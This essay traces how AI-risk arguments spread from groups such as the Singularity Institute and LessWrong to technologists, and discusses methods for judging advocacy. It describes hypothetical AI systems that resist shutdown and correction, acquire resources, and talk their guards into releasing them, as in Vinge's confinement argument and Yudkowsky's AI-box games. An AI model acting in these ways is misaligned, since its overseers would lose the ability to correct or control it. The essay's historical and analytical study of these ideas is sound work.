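# How AI-risk arguments spread from advocacy groups to prominent technologists

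## The arguments and the groups that first made them

The AI-risk argument is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Scientists and novelists had suggested parts of it for decades, but in the 2000s only a few small organisations and online communities worked steadily to persuade others of it. By the end of 2015, some of the best-known people in technology had voiced a version: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft; Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; and the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. People disagree about how much of that change the small groups caused, which is a separate question from whether their research was good.

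### The argument in four steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence is a more capable AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend; early writers called it "Friendly AI".

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability. Computers keep improving and brains do not. Designing machines is also intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine still, and progress might then speed up sharply.
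2. Ability does not bring good goals. Forecasting what an action will lead to is one skill, and ranking the results is something else. A designer could join excellent forecasting to any ranking at all, including a foolish one.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to resist correction and gather resources. A machine with the goal of making paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, and more if it controls more metal, energy and computers. The same goes for a machine with the goal of curing diseases. Nobody has to program in a drive for survival or power.
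4. A mistake may be irreversible. Engineers normally watch a design fail, repair it and try again. If the failed design can outthink its makers and has reason to block the repair, they may get no second attempt.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only that a catastrophe could happen. How much to worry depends on how likely it is. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point on Econlib (2016). He thought that AIs being "not automatically nice" was a weak reason for alarm, because no person or species is automatically nice either. The argument, he wrote, needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible too, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer he was answering, agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter.

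Step 3 also assumes that an AI would pursue one goal consistently. When Yudkowsky described AI this way in a 2008 essay, a reader named Roko objected that human minds do not work like that, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves become more like that. Yudkowsky agreed about humans but not about self-rewriting minds. He has argued elsewhere that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, because it judges each change by those goals.

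### Before the advocacy groups

The worry is much older than the advocacy groups. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. Muehlhauser also quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Although Muehlhauser was then running the Singularity Institute, the main advocacy group, he concluded that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed from person to person.

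In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew two lessons from a checkers program that could beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. A machine can go beyond its designer's abilities, and it can act so fast that its designer understands the danger only when it is too late to switch the machine off. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He gave two examples of machines carrying out their instructions literally: a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games wins on points even though the country is lost.

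Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads Wiener as warning that capable machines might question human control and try to reverse it. Wiener gives this reading some support in one passage, where he compares intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who came to dominate his Roman master. But most of Wiener's article is about machines that do exactly what someone told them to do.

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. It could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends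 on building the machine early, but Muehlhauser showed that Good had already written in 1959 that the result might be utopia or extermination. By 1970 Good was explaining why an off switch might not help, since the machine could recommend its own operators, pay them well and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

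Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point beyond which human forecasts fail. He thought confining the machine would not work, because if it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it would have, in effect, years to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to its escape. He thought strict built-in rules would also fail, because they would make the machine less able and competitors would build unrestricted ones. Human extinction was one possible result. Vinge also said he might be wrong if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, because hardware progress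 could then level off long before machines caught up.

By 1993 all four steps were in print, spread across a science journal, a computing annual, a conference paper and a good deal of fiction. Later advocates did not draw on these sources equally. Muehlhauser left Wiener's article out of his list of early ideas. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a comment by Jonah Sinick, which it dates to 2013, on how closely the article resembles Yudkowsky's thinking. Good's influence is clearer, since Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins with Good's paragraph.

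Bill Joy is the most important precursor for understanding how technologists came to worry, because he was a technologist himself, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 he published a long essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He wrote that his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil meant this as good news. Joy read a preprint of Kurzweil's book, then a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and became frightened.

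Joy's argument differs from the four steps. He grouped the three technologies together because their products can copy themselves and because small groups could use them without large factories or rare materials. On robots he quoted Moravec, who expected superior machines to outbid people for matter, energy and space, which could happen through competition alone, without any faulty goal. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, with inspections modeled on those of the treaty against biological weapons. His friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, was unmoved and told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

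Joy's essay appeared three months before the Singularity Institute was founded. Evidently, a prominent technologist could come to warn the public about intelligent machines by reading optimists, without an advocacy group's involvement. One case cannot show how common this was.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about building superintelligent AI. On 1 January 2000 he announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010 (Yudkowsky 2000). That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In September, when someone on a mailing list asked whether the institute would study the coming Singularity or practise a belief system, he replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (Yudkowsky 2000).

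When he was young, Yudkowsky argued for building superintelligence quickly, an argument he later criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect any decision about what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the task required a superintelligence. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do. The argument rested on an unstated assumption that any mind intelligent enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. In another essay, Yudkowsky summarized his youthful belief as the idea that superintelligence would imply "supermorality".

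He abandoned the assumption in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, he treated good goals as something to design into an AI, but by his own account he still saw this as a precaution. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the break came while he was working on a science-fiction story about an unthinking device that forces a chosen outcome to happen. The device gave him a third example, after human intelligence and natural selection, of what he named an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

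In the standard formula for rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over every possible outcome *o*. P is the agent's forecast of how likely each outcome is if it takes that action, and U is the score it gives the outcome. More intelligence means better forecasts and a wider search for actions, but nothing in the formula makes U score kinder outcomes any higher. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools such as "computers without programs to run".

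In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he placed this change in late 2002, when he wrote that he knew he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He was recalling these events in 2008 and warned that he was unsure of their order. One reader who had followed him at the time remembered most of the change as coming a year earlier. The posts from 2000 make clear, however, that the organisation that would become the best-known source of warnings about superintelligence began as an attempt to build one. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

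Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, put the argument into academic form. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI introduced the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips because its goal is to make them. He later named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis built on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Both theses are central to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

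Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the institute's work in 2016, judged that the institute was not the first to discuss the dangers of advanced AI but was an early and prominent promoter of the concern. The funder knew of detailed writing by the institute on alignment from 2001, when very few others gave the problem much attention. That judgment seems fair, since writers before 2000 typically gave the danger a few striking paragraphs and moved on. The legal scholar Richard Posner also discussed the risk at some length in a 2004 book, and the institute later described his analysis as apparently independent of Yudkowsky and Bostrom's.

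### The organisations and communities

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It spent its early years mostly explaining AI risk. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned mainly to technical research.

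Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or permanent ruin. In 2014, the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area to reduce such risks from powerful technologies. The institute organised a conference on AI in Puerto Rico the next year.

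LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, opened in 2009. It grew out of essays Yudkowsky had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. LessWrong's readers became the core of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in probability, errors in thinking, and often AI. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members came to rank AI risk among the most pressing problems.

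These circles shared many members. In the 1990s, an email list for transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human limits, was used to test ideas that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Tallinn, a founder at Cambridge, was also an important early funder of AI-risk work. So when several of these groups made the same case, their opinions were not independent.

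### Dates, 2000 to 2015

Most of these dates follow Timelines Wiki.

- April 2000: Bill Joy publishes "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*.
- July 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2003: Nick Bostrom publishes the paperclip thought experiment.
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2008: Steve Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives".
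- 2009: LessWrong opens.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launches at Cambridge.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Max Tegmark and others found the Future of Life Institute.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference and releases an open letter on AI.
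- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI.

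## How to judge advocacy apart from research

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both did research and tried to change what other people thought about AI. An organisation can do one of these well and the other badly, so they should be judged separately. Judging the research means asking whether a paper is right, new and usable, while judging the advocacy means asking what other people came to believe, say, fund or do because of the organisation.

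Advocacy and research have to be judged on different evidence. A mathematician can judge a proof by reading it, even if its author has never persuaded anyone. To judge advocacy, someone has to find out, often years later, why people changed their minds, and estimate what they would have done if the advocates had never reached them.

### Mistakes that come from keeping one account

A billionaire who gives money to an AI-risk group may have heard the argument from a friend or read it in a popular book. Unless he checked the group's theorems, his gift is no evidence that they are correct, though some people treat famous supporters as evidence of good papers.

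A group can have influence even if its papers are weak, though some people assume otherwise. Bill Joy's conversation with Ray Kurzweil changed Joy's mind without adding anything to science. Open Philanthropy described MIRI as an early and prominent promoter of concern about AI risk, which could be true whatever the quality of MIRI's proofs.

Persuading people doesn't show that an argument is correct. Yudkowsky found supporters both for his early plan to build superintelligence quickly and for his later case against it, and at most one of those positions can be right. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo (2018) argues that we should consider whether advocates are converts when we assess them. Yudkowsky is a convert, but people also convert to false views.

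When an argument persuades people, that is better evidence for it if they could have spotted a mistake and had a reason to look for one. If an AI researcher sets out to refute the claim that most goals give a machine reasons to resist correction, and ends up accepting it, that is stronger evidence than the agreement of an investor who enjoyed a book about it.

### Where the accounts overlap

Research can itself be a way to persuade people. BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, summarises a paper that defines advocacy broadly enough to include every form of research, along with journalism, coalition-building and lobbying. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is clearly both research and advocacy. If someone refuted its main theses, its value as research would fall and so would the case that its influence had been good, but it would still have persuaded the same people.

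Research makes advocates more credible. A technologist who can't assess an argument may trust it because an Oxford philosopher made it, or because the group behind it publishes technical papers. Even poor papers can add credibility until competent people read them.

Advocacy also recruits researchers. Suppose a student discovers alignment through LessWrong and six years later proves something useful. LessWrong's advocacy recruited the student, but the proof is the student's research, and an evaluator who also listed it as LessWrong's research would count it twice. Recruitment can also look like failure in an organisation's own records. For example, some American political groups train young writers and activists who regularly leave for more prominent employers, which helps the wider movement.

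### From activity to outcome

Advocacy must go through several steps before it can affect the world. Evaluators can look for evidence at each step, though each also has a signal that looks like success but may not be.

| Step | A possible measure | A typical false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Essays, talks and meetings the group completed | A busy year with no relevant audience |
| Exposure | Which technologists read or heard the argument, and when | Downloads by people who never opened the file |
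| Belief | The same people's views before and after | Agreement from people who already held the view |
| Public endorsement | Dated statements in the person's own words | A signature on a letter vague enough for sceptics to sign |
| Money | New gifts that did not replace similar giving | A donor moving money from one safety group to another |
| Conduct | Costly choices, such as delaying a product | A safety team the company wanted anyway for its reputation |
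| Final outcome | A change in the chance of catastrophe | The fact that no catastrophe has happened yet |

Most people who read an essay don't act on it. If 10,000 people read it, 5% of them accept its argument and 2% of those act on it, then ten people act. One of the ten may matter more than the other nine together, so the number of readers is a poor measure of the essay's effect.

People can also skip steps or respond in ways the advocates may not have wanted. A donor may give money and never speak in public. Advocates may convince a founder that superintelligence could kill everyone, and he may then decide that he should build it before somebody less careful does.

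The last row differs from the others because nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe. An evaluator might show that a group persuaded a hundred researchers to work on alignment, but whether this made the world safer depends on the AI-risk argument being right and their research helping. Those questions belong to the research account.

### Can anyone measure advocacy?

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two American campaigns, one for health-care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both lasted more than ten years, were well funded and courted big interest groups. Congress passed health-care reform in 2010, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. If so, anyone who studied only the winning campaign would learn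 the wrong lessons.

They also argued that no single organisation is ever responsible for a political success, although many claim to have been decisive. One group's work often benefits another, and every advocate has an incentive to exaggerate. They advised funders to evaluate organisations instead of particular campaigns, looking at how well each one adapts, whether its peers listen to it, and what it does for others. This takes trained judgment, and they compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who only partly trusts her sources.

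Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, of the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed in the same journal. They argued that funders can set targets for advocacy in advance and check them against objective data. Their foundation had helped pay for a 2009 report on how American schools rate teachers. Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, cited the report in a speech, and the three took this as clear evidence that its publisher was having an impact. For a later report, they planned to measure media coverage and downloads.

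Duncan's speech shows that the report reached his office but not that it changed his mind, because a politician who already wanted to reform teacher ratings would have been glad to cite it. Teles later gave downloads and page views as examples of "vanity metrics" in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*.

Teles and Schmitt rely on evaluators' judgment, but if politics is as erratic as they believe, evaluators will have trouble learning good judgment from it. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s *Assessing Advocacy* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition when their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they get long practice, as chess players do. Evaluators should at least set out their reasoning so others can check it, using methods such as contribution analysis or process tracing.

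### Contribution analysis

Attribution means working out how much of a change one actor caused. Contribution means only that the actor was part of the cause. John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked in Canada's national audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. In a short guide, *Contribution Analysis*, Mayne (2008) gave four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result:

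1. The programme rests on a plausible account of how it should work, which evaluators call a theory of change. An AI-risk group might expect technologists to read its essays, accept the argument and then speak or donate.
2. The group did what it planned to do.
3. The expected steps happened. Technologists did read the essays, and their views did change afterwards.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either found them unimportant or given them their share of the credit.

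The evaluator first states the causal question and draws the chain of steps, with the assumptions behind each one. She gathers the existing evidence, writes a first version of the story and looks for its weakest links. Then she collects new evidence about those links and revises the story, repeating this as often as necessary. In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane, Levine and colleagues adapt the method to advocacy and have the evaluator list rival explanations at the start, when she draws the chain.

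The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for AI risk. A group's own files can often show that it had a plan, carried it out and reached people, but they are much less likely to show what else those people were reading, or whether the progress of AI would have worried them anyway.

Mayne also separated what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. MIRI controlled what it published. It could directly influence the people who came to its events, but it had much less influence over a chief executive who heard the argument third-hand. Claims about indirect influence need more evidence. For a vaccination programme, counting injections may be enough, because evidence from earlier programmes shows that the injections produce immunity. Nobody has shown that essays about superintelligence reliably change chief executives' plans, so counting essays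 isn't enough.

Testimony alone cannot establish whether advocates influenced someone. Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, argued that participants' opinions about who contributed are not central to a contribution claim. Laura Hopkins, in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, reports that some decision-makers avoid crediting outsiders, so their accounts may understate advocates' influence, while advocates' own accounts may overstate it. Witnesses are more useful on particular facts, such as what they read, when they read it and what they had thought before.

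Contribution analysis takes a lot of work. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) quotes an experienced team that could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. Evaluators have also applied the method in such different ways that, according to the World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, it is now unclear what kinds of claim it supports. A finding of contribution can also be true but trivial, since almost everyone who has written about dangerous machines contributed something to the spread of the AI-risk argument.

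### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing is the close study of a case for clues that help distinguish rival explanations. In *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), David Collier sorts clues into four tests, based on whether the clue must be present if the explanation is right and whether it is enough to establish the explanation.

In an invented example, a software founder starts to warn the public about AI in June, and the hypothesis is that an advocacy group's essay was one cause.

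- Straw in the wind: the founder has friends who read LessWrong. This makes the hypothesis slightly more likely, but many people with such friends never worry about AI.
- Hoop: the founder must have met the essay's argument before June, either directly or through someone else. If she gave the same warning in a talk before anybody had written the essay, the hypothesis is finished. If she read the essay in May, it survives, but so do its rivals.
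- Smoking gun: in May the founder emailed a colleague that she had thought AI harmless until she read the essay the night before. It is hard to explain this email unless the essay influenced her. The lack of such an email would prove little, because few people write one.
- Doubly decisive: a clue that must be there if the hypothesis is right and cannot be there if it is wrong. Single clues this good are rare, so investigators usually have to combine several weaker ones to rule out every rival.

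Collier illustrates such a combination with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies from a blow to the head. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night, which clears the main suspect, an outsider. The trainer couldn't have struck himself so hard, so the only remaining suspect is the horse, which did kick him.

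Holmes can reason this way because only one suspect struck the blow, but a change of mind can have several causes. The founder may have read the essay, lost a game to a program and listened to a worried friend, and it may have taken all three to change her mind. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed later work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Evidence that the essay influenced the founder is therefore not necessarily evidence that her friend did not.

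Collier also warns that a clue's strength depends on the investigator's assumptions. Holmes finds an odd surgical knife with the dead trainer. The knife is a smoking gun if nobody would carry one innocently, and a straw in the wind if some people would. Borrowed vocabulary raises the same difficulty. A technologist who talked about paperclip maximizers in 2004 had very probably come across Bostrom's work or someone who knew it. Once the example became common, using it was much weaker evidence of that connection.

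### Bayes' rule and testimony

Bayes' rule turns the four tests into a continuous scale. In its odds form, it is:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before the evidence × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability if it is false. A smoking gun has a very low P(E | not H), which makes the fraction large. In a hoop test, P(E | H) is close to 1, so the hypothesis is very unlikely if the evidence is missing.

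In the founder's case, H is the claim that she would not have begun her warnings when she did without the essay. Suppose the odds of H are 1 to 3 at first, a probability of 25%. She then tells an interviewer that the essay changed her mind. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she would say this if H were true, and a 15% chance if H were false, since people misremember and may like to credit a famous author. The fraction is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. Multiplying the initial odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

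The result depends heavily on the 15%. If the interviewer had asked her to name an essay that influenced her, or if she had since joined the advocacy group's board, 40% might be a better figure. The fraction would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to 33%. If she had talked about her change of mind without mentioning the essay, that would also be evidence, and with the original figures the probability would have dropped from 25% to about 14%. If a friend repeats the story only because he heard it from her, his account adds no evidence, because he would repeat it whether it was true or false.

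Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, caution that researchers cannot specify such probabilities unambiguously. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary. They still consider the exercise useful because it shows where people disagree. For example, two evaluators who arrive at 57% and 33% can see that they differ over how readily people credit an essay that did not change their minds, and can look for evidence about that.

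Befani and Stedman-Bryce used the approach to evaluate a real campaign for universal health care in Ghana. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says that the approach can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of a programme. The founder's 57% is the probability that the essay made some difference, not a measure of how much difference it made.

### Speed-up

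One way to measure the size of the difference is speed-up, the time by which advocacy brought forward a change that would have come anyway:

speed-up = date of the change without advocacy − actual date of the change

If a company set up an alignment team in 2015 and would have done so in 2018 without advocacy, the speed-up is three years. With a steady staff of ten, the company gains about thirty person-years of work. If advocacy delayed the team, the speed-up is negative. If the company would never have set one up, speed-up doesn't apply, and the whole team is an effect of the advocacy.

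Measuring the speed-up suits AI risk because the main ideas were in print before the advocacy groups existed, and better AI would probably have led more people to them. Some technologists would eventually have begun to worry anyway, so it is more useful to ask how much later they would have done so without the groups. A group can definitely have caused a founder's concern and still have made little difference. If the founder would have read Joy's essay a month later and reacted the same way, the speed-up is one month.

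An evaluator can't observe when a change would have happened without the advocates, but can estimate it by looking at similar people they did not reach, and should give a range. If it seems equally likely that the advocates brought the change forward by one year or by five, reporting only the three-year average would hide too much uncertainty. Even six months may matter a lot if they fall just before a company makes a decision that it can't easily reverse.

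### Rare successes and yearly targets

If an advocacy group has a 5% chance each year of persuading someone who goes on to transform the field, the chance that it persuades no such person in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A funder who checks once a year will usually see no such success, just as he would if the group had no chance at all.

Suppose there are twenty such groups, equally good and independent. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 64%. If one does, it will look brilliant and the rest will look like failures, though they differ only in luck. Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates must have their bullet ready, but the spin mostly determines whether it fires on a given day. He and Schmitt therefore advised funders to back many different efforts and judge the results together, over the longest period they can manage.

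Change may also come in jumps. FutureEd's *Science of Advocacy* (2019), which draws on interviews with 16 academics and more than 200 works on the subject, compares changing policy to pushing an object across a table. It takes a hard push to start the object moving, and then it is more likely to travel a foot than an inch. A yearly measure would therefore show no progress until the policy changed.

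This reasoning can also excuse failure, because a hopeless group can say every year that its moment has not come. The early steps in the chain help here if the evaluator treats them as hoop tests. A thousand downloads do not prove that a group influenced anyone. But if after ten years the argument has not reached a single technologist through the group, even indirectly, the group has not influenced technologists.

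### Harm

Advocacy can also make things worse. Teles and Schmitt warn that early victories may rouse opponents and make later change harder. They also describe a long effort in American medicine to build support for standards based on comparing treatments. Its supporters won over the medical elite but did no grassroots work, and critics branded the idea as "death panels".

AI-risk advocates could put off the researchers they need, who may ignore a careful version of the argument if they hear an overconfident one first. They could tie the subject so closely to one small community that academics avoid it. They could also lead an ambitious technologist to build superintelligence sooner by convincing him that it is possible and near.

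Testimony is a poor guide to whether advocacy has put people off. Journalists ask famous converts what changed their minds but seldom look for researchers who heard a talk and dismissed it. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a talk, 30 begin to take the argument seriously, and 50 who had been open to it decide it is nonsense. The advocates can collect 30 success stories even though they lost 20 more people than they gained. To discover this, an evaluator would have to survey the whole audience and compare them with similar researchers who had not heard the talk. Even that count could be misleading, because if one of the 30 later runs a large AI company, that person's change of mind may matter more than the other 79 combined, for better or worse.

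## What the advocacy groups did, and the credit they claimed

Most numbers on the AI-risk groups' early work come from the groups themselves, often from posts that also asked readers for money. These posts are good evidence of what a group did and weaker evidence of how many people it reached. They are the weakest evidence of whose minds it changed, because the writers rarely had any way to find out.

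### The institute before its conferences

According to Muehlhauser's account in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the Singularity Institute was just Yudkowsky from 2000 to 2004. He wrote long documents on how to design a safe AI and discussed superintelligence on a mailing list called SL4. In 2002 he also tried to show that a dangerous AI could still do harm if its makers sealed it off and only talked to it. He played the AI in two conversations with volunteers who acted as its guards. According to Timelines Wiki, both let him out. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else could study how he had done it.

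Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's best-known donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and in February he joined its board of advisers. A prospective donor later reviewed the institute's tax filings and posted the results on LessWrong as *SIAI* (2011). He found that three men had given $323,000 in 2007: Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. He had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts. The institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, and its reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

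So before it held any conference, the institute had won over one prominent technologist, Thiel, at least enough for him to fund its work. His motive is less clear, because the institute's stated purpose was still to create a Friendly AI, and a donor might have cared more about getting a superintelligence than about the danger of a bad one.

### The Singularity Summits

In May 2006 the institute, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil put on the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford. It became an annual event in the San Francisco Bay Area, and from 2009 it alternated between New York and the Bay Area. Entry was free until 2008. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, nearly a third of what the three big donors gave that year. By 2010 tickets and sponsors brought in more than the conference cost.

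Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported an audience of more than 800 at the 2009 Summit, with weekend tickets at $498. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president, Michael Vassar, claimed about 1,000 attendees a year and coverage in *Time*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. That was a respectable audience for a small charity, but people came to hear about the Singularity, a much wider subject than the AI-risk argument. Kurzweil, the Summit's most famous speaker, was the optimist whose forecasts had frightened Bill Joy.

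Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke at most of the later Summits. But only one of the 21 sessions listed for 2010 had "Friendly AI" in its title, and others covered energy, ageing, animal intelligence and a mouse that regrows tissue. Someone could have attended the whole weekend without learning that the organisers feared superintelligence.

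Vassar blurred this distinction when he quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written that these were "ideas with tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Lanier was criticizing the Singularity movement in general. If many technologists in 2010 looked forward to merging with machines, that was not yet a success for people warning about extinction, though it may have made their warning easier to understand.

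The Summit's speakers probably mattered more than its audience, because the event put them in the same building as Yudkowsky and his donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind, and Hassabis used the event to meet Thiel. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark spoke in 2011, before they helped found the institutes in Cambridge and Boston.

Even so, the Summit did not necessarily lead to its speakers' later work. The *Strategic Plan* named David Chalmers and Steve Omohundro among speakers who had "gone on to produce important work" relevant to the institute's mission. Chalmers, a philosopher, is a reasonable example, since he spoke in 2009 and published a paper on the Singularity in 2010. Omohundro is a weaker example, because his 2007 talk was already about the nature of self-improving AI, so his interest in the subject predated his appearance. Legg's interest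 also came first, since his doctoral research was on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. The company also acquired the institute's name and web address (Singularity University, 2012), so the institute had to replace both. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

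### LessWrong and a Harry Potter story

In MIRI's later view, Yudkowsky's early direct appeals had attracted the wrong people, who were interested in future technology but not especially good at reasoning. When he explained why intelligence does not guarantee good goals, they typically replied with whatever the words brought to mind. He decided to write for people who wanted to think better and let them come to AI afterwards.

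He first did this in a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, which he finished in 2009, the year LessWrong opened. From 2010 to 2015 he also serialized *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote it and in 2013 gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies.

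By August 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, by the institute's count, and local groups in over twenty places. Most visitors were reading about probability and mistakes in thinking, so the number has the same weakness as the Summit's attendance figure. The institute valued the site more for the people it supplied. Its 2011 plan called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent", and many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it on LessWrong.

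To find out how well this worked, Muehlhauser usually asked people how they had become involved when they first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research. He reported in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the Harry Potter story had become the most common first contact, followed by the Sequences.

This is better than counting page views, because it starts with people who acted and works backwards. But Muehlhauser traced each account back until he reached someone at MIRI, a close friend of MIRI's, or something one of them had produced, so he would always find that MIRI's circle was involved. His method can show which of the circle's products brought people in, but not whether those people were already worried because of Vernor Vinge's novels or would have arrived a year later by another route. It also leaves out readers who enjoyed the story and did nothing.

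One account from outside the circle, by Holden Karnofsky, does not have this problem. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that everything he knew about the issue came from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and talking to Vassar. He believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it was a shame that many people laughed the subject off. He planned to attend that year's Summit.

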